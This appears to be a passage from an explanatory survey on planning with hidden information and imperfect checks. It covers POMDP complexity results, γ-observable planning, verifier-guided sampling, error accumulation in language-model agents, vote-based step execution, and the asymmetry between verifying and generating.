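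The order in which the robot looks also matters. Suppose opening and shutting the dishwasher door takes 20 seconds and a trip to the study takes 180. If the cup is in the dishwasher, looking there first takes 20 seconds, while going to the study first takes 180. If the cup is in the study, both orders take 200 seconds, because the robot has to open the dishwasher anyway to load the cup.

A robot without a camera could still do the job. It could open the door, drive to the study, close its gripper where the cup would be, drive back, open the gripper over a free slot and shut the door. This works in both possible states but always takes 200 seconds. Haslum and Jonsson (1999), in *Some Results on the Complexity of Planning with Incomplete Information*, call a planner conformant if its plans must work in every foreseeable case, and contingent if its plans can branch on what the agent senses.

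Some tasks require a robot to make a trip just to gather information. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 1999) describes an office robot that must be in the mail room to tell whether mail has arrived, and even there its sensors occasionally miss the mail. *Locally Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Merlin, Parikh and colleagues) studies robots that see objects perfectly within sensor range and not at all beyond it. Such a robot has to pass through places from which it can see the objects it needs, and a planner can use these places as subgoals.

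### How quickly the possibilities multiply

With n hidden yes-or-no facts, there are up to 2^n possible states. For example, if a robot can't see which of a dishwasher's eight slots are full, there are 256 possible states. If it knows that exactly six are full, only 28 remain.

A belief state can be any non-empty set of these states, so there are many more belief states than states:

| Hidden facts | Possible states | Possible belief states |
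|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 15 |
| 3 | 8 | 255 |
| 5 | 32 | About 4.3 billion |
| 8 | 256 | About 10^77 |

If the belief state also assigns a probability to each state, there are infinitely many.

Most of these belief states never occur. If the slots are independent and the robot inspects them one at a time, each slot is full, empty or unknown, which gives only 3^8 = 6,561 belief states. Haslum and Jonsson proved that planning without observation becomes much easier if every fact is either known or independent of the others, and remains so after every action. This condition fails if the robot knows that exactly one of the eight slots holds the red cup, because finding the cup in one slot shows that the other seven don't hold it.

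### The complexity ladder

Complexity theory classifies problems by how fast the time or memory they need in the worst case grows with the length of their description. The results in this part concern compact descriptions, which list facts and actions, as STRIPS did, instead of listing every state. The question is whether any plan is certain to reach the goal. Four classes matter here, and each contains the ones above it:

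- **PSPACE:** problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, though it may take exponential time.
- **EXP:** problems that it can solve in exponential time.
- **EXPSPACE:** problems that it can solve with an exponential amount of memory.
- **2-EXP:** problems that it can solve in doubly exponential time, such as 2^(2^n) steps.

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. A problem at least as hard as everything in EXP certainly has no polynomial-time solution (Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 2001, *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*). A problem at least as hard as everything in PSPACE very likely has none either, but no one has proved that PSPACE contains problems that take more than polynomial time.

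When the agent knows the starting state and its actions have predictable effects, planning is PSPACE-complete, as Tom Bylander proved in 1994. Rintanen (2004), in *Complexity of Planning with Partial Observability*, completed the picture for agents that may start in any of several states. Planning is complete for the following classes:

| What the agent can observe | Predictable actions | Actions with uncertain effects |
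|---|---|---|
| The whole state | PSPACE | EXP |
| Nothing | EXPSPACE | EXPSPACE |
| Part of the state | EXPSPACE | 2-EXP |

Haslum and Jonsson proved that planning without observation is EXPSPACE-complete. Such a plan never has to return to an earlier belief state, so if one exists, there is one with at most 2^(2^n) steps. A program can search for it while storing only the current belief state and a step counter. Both fit in exponential memory, although the search may take far longer than exponential time.

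Rintanen's proof shows how a problem with a short description can require a plan to keep track of a very large amount of information. The problem encodes a computation on an exponentially long tape but stores the contents of only one cell, and during execution there is no way to tell which one. A plan that gets any cell wrong fails in the case where that cell is the stored one, so a plan that is certain to succeed has to get every cell right.

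If the agent knows its starting state and its actions have predictable effects, it can work out the current state from the actions it has taken, so planning is PSPACE-complete however little it can observe. For example, a robot that loaded a dishwasher still knows what is inside after the door closes, provided that no cup slipped and no one has opened the door since.

Rintanen (2016) points out in *Computational Complexity in Automated Planning and Scheduling* that choosing only the next action doesn't avoid the difficulty. To be sure that an action is safe, the agent needs to know that some plan still leads from the resulting belief state to the goal. A perfect process verifier has to determine whether such a plan exists, so it can take as much computation as planning itself.

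### Why partial observation ranks above none

Planning with some information is harder than planning with none, even though extra information can't make a good plan worse (the agent can always ignore it). The classes measure how hard it is to find a plan, or to show that none exists, over all problems of a given kind. Problems with partial observation include those in which the agent observes nothing, so they must be at least as hard.

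Planning with partial observations can be harder than planning with none, because observations allow many more plans. An agent with six actions and no sensors has 6^10, or about 60 million, possible plans of ten steps. If it gets a yes-or-no observation after each action, its plan can specify a different action for every sequence of observations. The plan then contains up to 1,023 actions instead of ten, which gives about 10^796 possible plans. One of these may succeed where every plan without observations fails, but a planner may have to search much longer to find it.

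Full observation also allows branching, but it reduces the belief state to a single state after every action. With partial observation, the planner may have to handle both branching and large belief states.

### Adding probabilities

A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, gives the probability of each result of an action and of each observation in each state. It also assigns rewards, and the planner tries to maximise their expected total. The belief state becomes a probability distribution b, which the agent updates after an observation y by Bayes' rule:

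new probability of state x = P(y | x) · b(x) / Σ_z P(y | z) · b(z)

The sum in the denominator runs over all states z.

Suppose the dishwasher has a glass door covered in steam. Half the time, the robot's camera correctly reports whether the cup is inside. Otherwise it answers at random, so it is right 75% of the time. If the robot starts with even odds, one report of "inside" raises the probability that the cup is inside to 75%, a second raises it to 90%, and a third to 96%. This assumes that the errors are independent, which may be false if the same patch of steam causes all of them.

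In 1987, Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved that finding an optimal plan for a POMDP with a finite horizon is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory. This holds even though their POMDP descriptions list every state and so grow with the number of states. Such a list can be long. The office robot of Boutilier and colleagues has five locations, five degrees of tidiness in the laboratory and four yes-or-no facts, which gives 400 states. Ten more yes-or-no facts would raise this to 409,600.

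Planning is difficult partly because the best action may depend on the agent's whole history of actions and observations. With six actions and two possible observations per step, there are 12^20, or about 4 × 10^21, histories of 20 steps.

Settling for a nearly optimal plan doesn't make planning tractable in general. Lusena and colleagues proved that no polynomial-time method can guarantee a plan within a fixed percentage of the best possible reward for every finite-horizon POMDP, unless every problem in PSPACE can be solved in polynomial time.

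Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003) proved in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning and Related Stochastic Optimization Problems* that, with no limit on the horizon, it is undecidable whether a plan exists whose chance of success exceeds a given threshold. Rintanen explains that a longer plan may succeed more often, and that there is no general rule for how long a plan might have to be. A program that tries longer and longer plans will find a good enough one if it exists, but may never establish that there is none.

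A deadline removes this obstacle because it leaves only finitely many plans to compare. If rewards instead lose value at a fixed rate over time, a program can get as close as it likes to the best expected reward by ignoring the distant future, but whether that best reward exceeds an exact threshold remains undecidable in general.

### Sensors that always reveal something

These hardness proofs can use agents that learn almost nothing about the state. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, asked how much easier planning becomes when every observation carries some information. They call a POMDP γ-observable if any two probability distributions b and b′ over the states satisfy

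‖Oᵀb − Oᵀb′‖₁ ≥ γ · ‖b − b′‖₁

Here Oᵀb gives the probability of each observation if the agent's belief is b, and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences. The observation probabilities for two beliefs must therefore differ by at least γ times the difference between the beliefs. If γ is 0, some different beliefs may give the same observation probabilities.

The camera at the steamed-up door has γ = 1/2. Being certain that the cup is inside and being certain that it is outside are beliefs that differ by 2. The first belief predicts a report of "inside" with probability 75% and "outside" with probability 25%, and the second predicts the reverse. The predictions therefore differ by 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, which is half the difference between the beliefs. A sensor that reports the true state half the time and otherwise names a state at random also has γ = 1/2, regardless of the number of states.

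For a γ-observable POMDP, Golowich and colleagues give a planning method whose running time is at most

H · (OA)^(C · log(SH/ε) / γ⁴)

In this formula, H is the horizon, C is a constant, and O, A and S are the numbers of possible observations, actions and states. The plan's expected reward is at most ε below the best possible. For a fixed γ, the running time is quasipolynomial, meaning that the exponent grows only as fast as a power of the logarithm of the problem's size, n. When n is 1,000, n² is a million, n^(log n) is about 5 × 10^20, and 2^n is about 10^301.

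Halving γ multiplies the exponent by 2⁴ = 16. If OA raised to this exponent is a million when the sensor reports the true state half the time, it is 10^96 when the sensor does so a quarter of the time. A second bound by Golowich and colleagues has γ² in place of γ⁴, so halving γ multiplies its exponent by only four, but an additional logarithm makes this bound worse for long horizons and high precision.

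### Why old mistakes in belief fade

The method works because the planner needs only a short window of recent actions and observations. With 12 possible action-observation pairs per step, it has to consider 248,832 five-step windows instead of about 4 × 10^21 20-step histories.

An example with two robots that receive the same readings and take the same actions shows why this loses little. One has tracked its situation from the start, while the other has just lost its memory and considers every state equally likely. Because the sensor is γ-observable, the robots predict different readings as long as their beliefs differ. The actual readings tend to match the better-informed robot's predictions, so the other robot's updates bring its belief closer to the first one's.

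Each action changes both beliefs in the same way, so actions don't drive them further apart. A misleading reading sometimes does, which means the error shrinks on average but not necessarily at every step.

In the steamed-up dishwasher, the forgetful robot initially gives the wrong location a 50% probability. If the cup stays where it is, that probability falls to an average of 6.5% after 10 readings and 1.2% after 20.

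The general proof guarantees a much slower rate, with a measure of the error shrinking by at least a fraction γ⁴/2^40 per step on average. For γ = 1/2, halving it could take about 12 trillion steps. The theorem therefore shows how the required computation grows with the size of the problem, but it doesn't predict the planning time of an actual robot.

The result does not restrict how actions change the state. Golowich and colleagues consider this an advantage because a system's designer often can't change how its surroundings behave but may be able to add or improve sensors.

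### The limits of partial information

Golowich and colleagues also proved that no method can do much better in general, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis. This is the widely believed conjecture that solving 3SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables in the worst case. 3SAT is the problem of setting yes-or-no variables to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables.

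The proof turns a 3SAT problem into a planning task with many trials. Each trial selects one condition at random, and the agent has to satisfy it by setting the variables a few at a time. A sensor sometimes reveals which condition was selected, but over enough trials there will be some where it reveals nothing useful. To be sure of passing those, the agent needs settings that satisfy every condition, so a fast planner could also solve 3SAT quickly.

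It follows that no polynomial-time method exists, even when γ is fixed. The exponent in any method's running time must also grow at least in proportion to 1/γ, whereas this method's exponent grows in proportion to 1/γ⁴. The best possible dependence on γ is still unknown.

It might seem enough for the sensor to distinguish any two states. A small version of a counterexample by Golowich and colleagues shows why it isn't. Suppose a cup is in one of three cupboards, either upright or upside down, and a sensor turns on one of four lights. In each state, two of the lights are equally likely:

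| Cupboard | Cup upright | Cup upside down |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Light 1 or 3 | Light 2 or 4 |
| 2 | Light 1 or 2 | Light 3 or 4 |
| 3 | Light 1 or 4 | Light 2 or 3 |

Each of the six states has a different pair of lights. But if the cup is equally likely to be upright or upside down, each light comes on a quarter of the time whichever cupboard the cup is in. If a machine turns the cup at random before every reading, the robot can never learn from the lights which cupboard holds the cup. Golowich and colleagues proved that planning with such sensors can still take exponential time under the same hypothesis. Their definition of γ-observability excludes such cases by comparing probability distributions, not just pairs of states.

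### What this means for everyday tasks

The hardness results concern the most difficult problems of each kind as their descriptions grow longer. They don't show that a particular task is hard, or that typical tasks are. The red cup task has two possible states at the start, so a planner can list every belief state. Lusena and colleagues stress that existing methods can be fast and close to optimal on many POMDPs, even though no one can guarantee this for all of them.

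Planning is also easier when plans are short. Haslum and Jonsson showed that planning without observation falls from EXPSPACE to PSPACE if the plan's length can grow only polynomially with the size of the problem description. *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*, by Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, reports that the same kind of limit reduces fully observed planning with uncertain effects from EXP-complete to PSPACE-complete. Both problems can still be very hard, but many household plans are only a few dozen steps long.

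The theorem of Golowich and colleagues requires each observation to be informative on its own, which rules out even some trivial planning problems. While an opaque dishwasher door is shut, the camera image is the same whether or not the cup is inside, so γ is zero and the theorem doesn't apply, even though the robot could simply open the door and look. Golowich and colleagues left open whether a similar guarantee is possible when observations are informative only as a sequence. Their method also assumes that the planner already knows how often the sensor is wrong, which it may not know for a check on the robot's progress.

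How much harder hidden facts make planning in practice depends largely on what each observation can reveal. If one of 1,024 changes to a program introduced a fault, a software agent can find it in ten tests by always testing the version halfway through the remaining changes. The tests don't alter the program, and each one halves the belief state. This works because the fault shows up every time. If it appears in only one run in ten, a passed test rules out very little, and the agent has to repeat each test many times.

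An agent trying to restore trust between two teams has few reliable ways to observe how much trust exists. It can ask the members how they feel, but resentful people may give the same polite answers as contented ones, and asking may itself change how they feel. Even a POMDP with very poor sensors assumes that there is a true state to estimate, which is doubtful if the teams don't agree on what trust consists of.

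## What happens to a plan when the checks are sometimes wrong?

A completion check that misses some failures can still make a long plan much more likely to succeed. Suppose each step succeeds with probability p, the check notices a failure with probability d, and the agent can then retry the step once. A step ends well if the first attempt succeeds, or if it fails, the check notices and the retry succeeds:

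probability that a step ends well = p + (1 − p) · d · p

For a plan of 20 steps, this has to happen 20 times in a row. The table gives the results for p = 0.9, with unlimited retries for comparison.

| Failures the check notices | One step ends well | All 20 steps end well | All 20, with unlimited retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 12% | 12% |
| 50% | 94.5% | 32% | 34% |
| 90% | 98.1% | 68% | 80% |
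| All | 99% | 82% | 100% |

If the check misses half of all failures, unlimited retries add only two percentage points, because the agent retries only the failures the check catches.

The formula assumes that the check never rejects a successful step, that a failed attempt does no damage, and that every attempt has the same chance of success whatever happened before. Real tasks often break all three assumptions.

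### False alarms

A false alarm makes the agent repeat a step it has already completed. Repeating "open the door" when the door is open only wastes time, but taking a cup out of the rack and placing it again may spoil a good result. If f is the probability of a false alarm after a success, and a repeat always replaces the earlier result, the formula becomes

p + p · (1 − p) · (d − f)

The check helps only to the extent that d, its chance of catching a failed step, exceeds f, its chance of rejecting a correct one. With d = 0.9, the 20-step plan succeeds 68% of the time if f = 0 and 57% of the time if f = 0.1. A check that rejects everything catches every failure, but the plan succeeds only 12% of the time, the same as with no check.

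False alarms matter less if the agent can repeat a step until an attempt passes. With a detection rate d of 0.9, raising the false alarm rate f from 0 to 0.1 then lowers success only from 80% to 78%. If d also falls to 0.8, success drops to 61%. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) describes the same asymmetry for programs that check written reasoning. The system can ask for another attempt if the checker wrongly rejects a step, but it builds on the error if the checker wrongly accepts one.

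It can be worth letting a verifier risk accepting a wrong step. Balcan and colleagues proved that for some verifiers that learn as they go, allowing one more wrong acceptance can prevent arbitrarily many wrong rejections. Their verifiers check whether each step follows correctly from the ones before it, not whether it brings the solution closer.

False alarms make up a larger share of all alarms as the agent improves. If a check flags 90% of failed steps (d = 0.9) and 10% of successful ones (f = 0.1), half of the alarms are false when the agent succeeds at 90% of its steps, and eleven out of twelve are false when it succeeds at 99%.

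### Failures that damage later steps

A failed attempt can leave the task in a worse state. If a robot knocks a cup over while reaching for it, the second grasp is harder than the first. If retries work only half the time, a check that detects 90% of failures gives the 20-step plan a 32% chance of success. A check that detects only 50% of failures gives the plan the same chance when retries work as often as first attempts.

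*HELM* (Zeng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) studied this on simulated robot arms. The robot model OpenVLA completed 91.2% of tasks averaging 2.3 subgoals, but only 58.4% of tasks averaging 5.8. If every subgoal failed independently at the rate implied by the shorter tasks, OpenVLA would have completed about 79% of the longer ones. Damage from earlier failures could explain the difference, but the longer tasks may also contain harder subgoals.

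Zeng and colleagues added a memory, a failure predictor and a recovery method to OpenVLA, then compared two ways to recover. The robot completed 81.5% of the longer tasks when it tried to return to an earlier recorded state before retrying, and 76.3% when it planned onward from the damaged state. The gap was wider when the researchers deliberately moved an object or changed the state of the gripper. The robot then recovered in 54.2% of cases by going back and in 38.7% by planning onward. Going back works only if the robot can reverse its actions, and Zeng and colleagues haven't tested the method on a real robot.

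### Hard steps and hard tasks

The formula treats all steps as equally likely to succeed. Suppose instead that 16 of the 20 steps never fail and the other four succeed half the time. The average success rate is still 90%, but without checks the plan succeeds only 6% of the time instead of 12%. With a perfect check and one retry per step, it succeeds 32% of the time instead of 82%. A retry also does little against traps such as the lock described earlier, where the second attempt fails for the same reason as the first.

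Differences between tasks have the opposite effect on average results. If half of all tasks have steps that never fail and the other half have steps that succeed 80% of the time, steps again succeed 90% of the time on average. But even without checks, the agent completes 51% of 20-step tasks, because it always completes the easy ones.

This complicates attempts to measure how errors accumulate. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that agents face a constant risk of failure for each minute a person would need for the task. An agent that completes half of one-hour tasks would then complete about 80% of 20-minute tasks. Ord later concluded in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the risk probably falls during a task.

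*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) objects that success rates on tasks of different lengths can't establish this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern. In the mixture above, the average risk falls from 10% at the first step to 2.4% at the tenth, although no task has become safer. By then, the agent has failed most of the hard tasks, so most attempts still running are on easy tasks.

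*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) projects that success rates fall from 42% over eight steps to 24% over 100. These figures can't both hold if every step is equally reliable, because an agent with a 42% chance of completing eight steps would then complete 100 only about twice in 100,000 attempts. Running the same task repeatedly and recording where each run failed would provide better evidence than averaging over many tasks.

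### A slightly wrong process verifier

A process verifier's errors can also vary in size. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* considers verifiers that give each unfinished text a score. For a yes-or-no requirement, the correct score is the probability that the generator will produce an acceptable text if it continues from there. A program then picks each new symbol with a probability proportional to the generator's probability for that symbol multiplied by the score of the text with that symbol added.

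With exact scores, this removes the bias in the earlier example of three-symbol texts that must contain at least one 0. The score is 1 after a first 0 and 3/4 after a first 1, so the program starts with 0 four times in seven, which matches the share of acceptable texts that start with 0.

Small errors in the scores can add up. In the paper's first example, the generator picks *a*, *b* or *c* with equal probability, and acceptable texts contain no *c*. The verifier is exact except that it overrates every text ending in *a* by a factor of 1 + ε. If ε is 0.1, the program picks *a* 52.4% of the time instead of 50%.

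Over 100 symbols, it writes about 52 a's instead of 50, well within the usual variation of about five either way. Over 10,000 symbols, it writes about 5,238 instead of 5,000, although the usual variation is only about 50. The shift grows in proportion to the length H, while chance variation grows only as √H. The gap between the resulting distribution and the correct one therefore grows as ε√H, until the two hardly overlap.

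Every text in this example is still acceptable, because the verifier gives any text with a c a score of zero. The error would not harm a planner that needs only one valid plan, but it matters if the program should produce the full variety of valid texts in the right proportions.

A delay in the verifier's score can do more damage. In the second example, each symbol is 0 or 1, and texts with more 1s are better. The correct program would pick 1 about 73% of the time. If the verifier's score always leaves out the newest symbol, it is never wrong by more than a factor of two, but both options get the same score, so the program picks 1 only half the time. A robot has the same problem if it learns whether a cup's position was good only after placing the next cup.

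### Letting the search step back

A late score can't guide the current choice, but it can show that the previous one was bad. The paper's algorithm, VGB, makes use of this by sometimes erasing a symbol. From any unfinished text, it has two kinds of move:

- **Go back.** Erasing the last symbol has a weight equal to the score of the current text.
- **Go forward.** Adding a symbol has a weight equal to the generator's probability for that symbol multiplied by the score of the extended text.

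VGB picks a move at random in proportion to these weights. In the example with the late verifier, it goes back 65% of the time after a 0 and 41% after a 1, so it erases the worse symbol more often.

Stepping back also compensates for scores that are too high. An inflated score makes the program more likely to enter a branch, but also more likely to back out, since the same score sets the weight for going back. Over a long walk the two effects cancel, so the finished texts appear in the correct proportions even though the intermediate scores are wrong. The method generalises a random walk that Alistair Sinclair and Mark Jerrum published in 1989 for approximate counting and sampling.

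Letting the program go back makes the search longer. With exact scores, the weight for going back equals the total weight for going forward, so the program goes back half the time. Such a walk needs an average of H² moves to get H steps from its start, or 400 moves for the earlier task of writing 20 zeros. On the same task, a program that relies on a perfect process verifier needs 40 calls, and one that checks only at the end needs about 21 million.

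The main guarantee has two conditions:

1. Every score for an unfinished text must be within a factor of 1 + ε of the correct score.
2. The score for a finished text must be exact, so the program needs a reliable goal test.

The number of moves then grows roughly as H² · (1 + ε)⁴. A walk of fixed length may stop at an unfinished text. Repeating the walk until it ends at a finished text raises the total to about H³, but a small change to the algorithm reduces this to H².

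The first condition requires the verifier to give a text a score of zero if it can no longer succeed, and a positive score if it still can. The verifier can misjudge how promising a partial plan is, but not whether the plan can still succeed. The paper's second theorem allows scores that are accurate only on average, in a suitable sense, and final scores that are imperfect. It guarantees only that VGB gives most good answers a reasonable chance of appearing, and its bound on the number of moves grows as H⁵.

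VGB also relies on being able to erase a symbol freely, so the guarantee doesn't apply to steps an agent can't reverse.

With trained verifiers, VGB's benefits were modest. In one experiment, a small language model wrote test cases for a Python function. Over 20 runs of 1,000 valid test cases, VGB reduced the error in the distribution of test-case lengths by about a quarter compared with the simple method that never goes back. The two methods produced about the same variety of object types and share of distinct test cases, and VGB generally needed more computation.

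*Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026) later proved that VGB is a special case of a broader class of random walks that can return to earlier states. *Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets* (2026) adapted VGB to programs that generate continuous data by gradually removing noise. Larger verifier errors again slowed the search but didn't change what it converged to.

### Agents that see their own mistakes

When a language model carries out a plan, its errors usually stay in its context, the text it reads before each new step. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested whether this causes further errors. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to five-letter words. On each turn, they gave the model a word, and it had to add that word's number to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge.

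If accuracy per turn stayed constant at p, a model would have an even chance of completing ln(0.5)/ln(p) turns without a mistake. That is 69 turns at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%, so a small improvement in accuracy can make a model useful for much longer tasks.

But accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on. All except the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, yet even the best one in this test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an early mistake didn't automatically make later turns wrong.

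The decline could be due to the growing length of the context or to the errors in it. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a history that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, larger models did better, and those with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect. Adding errors lowered accuracy, even in the largest models. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning and suggest that it arises because models learn to continue a text in the way that best fits what came before.

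Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, did not show this effect. The accuracy of Qwen3 models in their reasoning mode stayed stable at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their training rewards correct results, or because they no longer see their reasoning from earlier turns.

Showing a model only its most recent turns worked better than asking it to recheck its total at every turn. The model can do without earlier turns in this task because the latest total contains everything it needs from them. Rechecking helped some models at first, but it filled up their context sooner, and the Qwen3 reasoning models sometimes made arithmetic errors while doing it.

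Reasoning doesn't protect models in every setting, however. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave 11 reasoning models a problem together with a wrong solution to it, and asked them to check that solution before writing their own. On 21 problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, accuracy changed as follows:

| Model | No earlier solution | One wrong solution in view |
|---|---|---|
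| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.6% | 20.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 49.7% | 36.9% |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.4% | 99.4% |

Accuracy also fell on most benchmarks when the prompt stated that the earlier solution was wrong. On an arithmetic puzzle, the new solutions were closer in structure to the wrong one than fresh solutions were.

The two studies are compatible because they showed models different kinds of error. Sinha and colleagues showed their models short wrong answers to earlier turns, which the models could ignore. Cheng and colleagues showed theirs a complete wrong attempt at the problem the models had to solve, which is closer to what an agent sees when it retries a failed step.

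Under the retry formula with a perfect check, GPT-OSS-20B's average accuracy would rise from 59% to 83% if its second attempt were as good as a fresh one, but only to 67% if that attempt were as poor as those it makes when shown a wrong solution. Both estimates are optimistic because the problems the model fails the first time tend to be harder.

The wording of an error message can make the problem worse. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that agents built on small models can become more likely to repeat a tool call after seeing it fail. Repetition became about twice as likely when the error message quoted the failed call, as messages from many programming tools do by default. A harness can avoid this by describing what went wrong without quoting the call.

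### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that gives every step to a fresh model call to keep old errors out of the model's context. MAKER solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call received the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned one move and the resulting position.

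MAKER has no separate verifier. For each move, it collects answers until one of them is ahead of every other by k votes. If a single answer is right with probability p, and all wrong answers agree with one another (the worst case), the vote picks the right one with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

With one error per 1,000 answers, relying on a single answer for each move would give a chance of about 10^−456 of completing the puzzle. Requiring the winning answer to lead by two votes raises that chance to 35%, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. Each extra vote in the required lead allows plans about 1,000 times as long, so the number of votes grows only with the logarithm of the plan's length.

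Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three votes and a fairly small model, GPT-4.1-mini, and every move was correct. MAKER also discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. About one in ten answers above 700 tokens was wrong, compared with roughly one in 1,000 shorter ones. Discarding suspicious answers mattered mainly because their errors tended to fall on the same moves, where voting gives little protection.

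The method depends on small steps. If each call had to make 1,000 moves and each move were 99% reliable, very few answers would be entirely correct, and the expected cost would be more than 10,000 times as high.

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found a puzzle on which this approach breaks down. In Checkers Jumping, two groups of n pieces must swap places along a line, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. They gave models the strategy, isolated every move and required a lead of three votes. The model o4-mini solved 76% of attempts with 11 pieces on each side, 16% with 12 and none with 13, although 13 require only 195 moves.

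Most moves were almost free of errors, but o4-mini got a few wrong more than half the time. Voting makes errors on such moves more likely. If the right answer has a 40% chance and a single wrong answer has the other 60%, voting until one answer leads by three votes picks the right one only 23% of the time. GPT-5.2 solved none of its attempts with 15 pieces on each side but 96% with 16, which suggests that particular positions caused the failures rather than the number of moves.

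Pushkin and Abbé's own system takes several votes on the next move and accepts a unanimous answer, so it would accept a wrong move if every vote agreed on it. If the votes differ, the model predicts eight moves ahead from both the current and previous positions, and the system pools the predictions. A wrong move may soon lead to a contradiction, which gives the model a chance to correct it. With this method, o4-mini succeeded in 76% of attempts with 13 pieces on each side.

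Shared errors can undo most of the benefit of voting. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models nine voters who usually err independently but sometimes all become unreliable together. Suppose each voter is wrong 10% of the time normally and 90% of the time during a shared failure, which happens in one case out of 20. Each voter is then wrong 14% of the time overall, and the majority is wrong in 5.1% of cases. If voters with the same 14% error rate erred independently, the majority would be wrong in only 0.4% of cases. Pushkin and Abbé found that different models struggle with largely different moves, so using several models as voters might reduce shared errors.

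Shared errors can also hide a problem from developers. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of research on long tasks, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) warn that the step-by-step signals used to train agents may rest on the same assumptions about what counts as progress as the signals used to evaluate them.

MAKER's result depends heavily on the puzzle's known decomposition. The prompt contains a strategy that leads to the goal, so every correct move brings the goal closer and the system never has to judge whether a step is worth taking. The only history a fresh call to the model needs is the current position and the previous move. Each step has one right answer, so a program can count votes by exact comparison. Meyerson and colleagues could also measure the model's error rate in advance because they knew the right answer for any position.

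An agent that translates a program into another language has to decide how to divide the work. It also can't rely on exact comparison to tell whether two answers agree, because two correct translations of a module may not share a single line. Meyerson and colleagues suggest using a language model to decide whether two answers are equivalent, but that would add another check that can be wrong. In a preliminary experiment, they also had models propose and vote on ways to divide up the multiplication of large numbers. They call the results promising, but leave open which important problems can be divided into steps this small.

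## Can a step be harder to check than to carry out?

Some steps take far more work to check than to carry out. Anyone can recommend a diet of nothing but bison and broccoli in one sentence, but it would take years to find out whether the diet is good for people in general. Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives this as an exception to the common pattern in which a task, such as a sudoku, takes much less work to check than to solve. He also mentions tasks that take about as much work to check as to do, such as adding two 900-digit numbers.

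### Verifier's law

Wei's "verifier's law" is that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to solve it. He lists five properties that make a task suitable:

1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on which solutions are good.
2. Speed: checking a solution takes seconds.
3. Scale: it is possible to check many solutions at the same time.
4. Low noise: the result of the check closely matches the quality of the solution.
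5. Continuous reward: the check can rank solutions instead of only accepting or rejecting them.

The problem of finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons with sides of length one, for example, has all five properties. A program can measure any proposed arrangement almost instantly, and a smaller outer hexagon is always better. Wei uses this as an example of a problem suited to AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions, scores them and improves on the best.

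The law is a rule of thumb about training, and Wei doesn't measure how strong the relationship is. His evidence is that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks, and that nearly all the popular ones have the first four properties. But he notes that a benchmark without them would struggle to become popular, so his evidence includes few hard-to-verify tasks for comparison.

A check that is impractical for training may still be good enough for carrying out a plan, because training requires checking thousands of attempts and an agent carrying out a plan may need to check only one. For example, a camera above a single dishwasher is enough to check whether a robot has loaded it, but training the robot with that one camera would be slow. The law does suggest that a trained agent is likely to do well on steps that a program could score quickly during training. A planner can use this by dividing the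 goal into such steps, as long as they lead to the goal.

A check can be worthwhile even when it takes more work than the step. In the earlier 20-step plan, where each step fails one time in ten, checking every step cut the average number of steps performed from about 165 to 22. This saves work as long as each check takes less than about six times the work of a step. If only one step in 100 fails, checking cuts the average from about 24 to 20, so each check must take less than about a fifth of the work of a step. These limits leave out the work of the final check.

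### The halting problem and the pile of sand

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that people's intuition that checking is easier than solving comes from an unrepresentative set of problems. They often have in mind the class NP, which consists roughly of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Most experts believe that some of these problems are hard to solve. If they are right, this shows only that checking is easier than solving for some problems whose solutions are easy to check, not for problems in general.

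His counterexample is writing a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops. This is easy, since the program can print one word and end. But no method can determine for every program whether it halts. Running the program isn't enough, because one that is still going after a year might stop the next day. A commenter mentioned a program that searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of arithmetic and stops if it finds one. Knowing whether that program halts requires knowing whether the axioms are consistent.

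In one reply, a commenter compared this to filling an order for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Anyone can do so by making a 12-inch pile. Checking a pile of 6.0000001 inches would require very precise instruments and an exact definition of "tall", but the customer can simply ask for a taller pile. Similarly, someone who has ordered a program that halts can send back any program that leaves room for doubt. Another commenter suggested requiring a proof with each program and rejecting any proof that is too hard to check.

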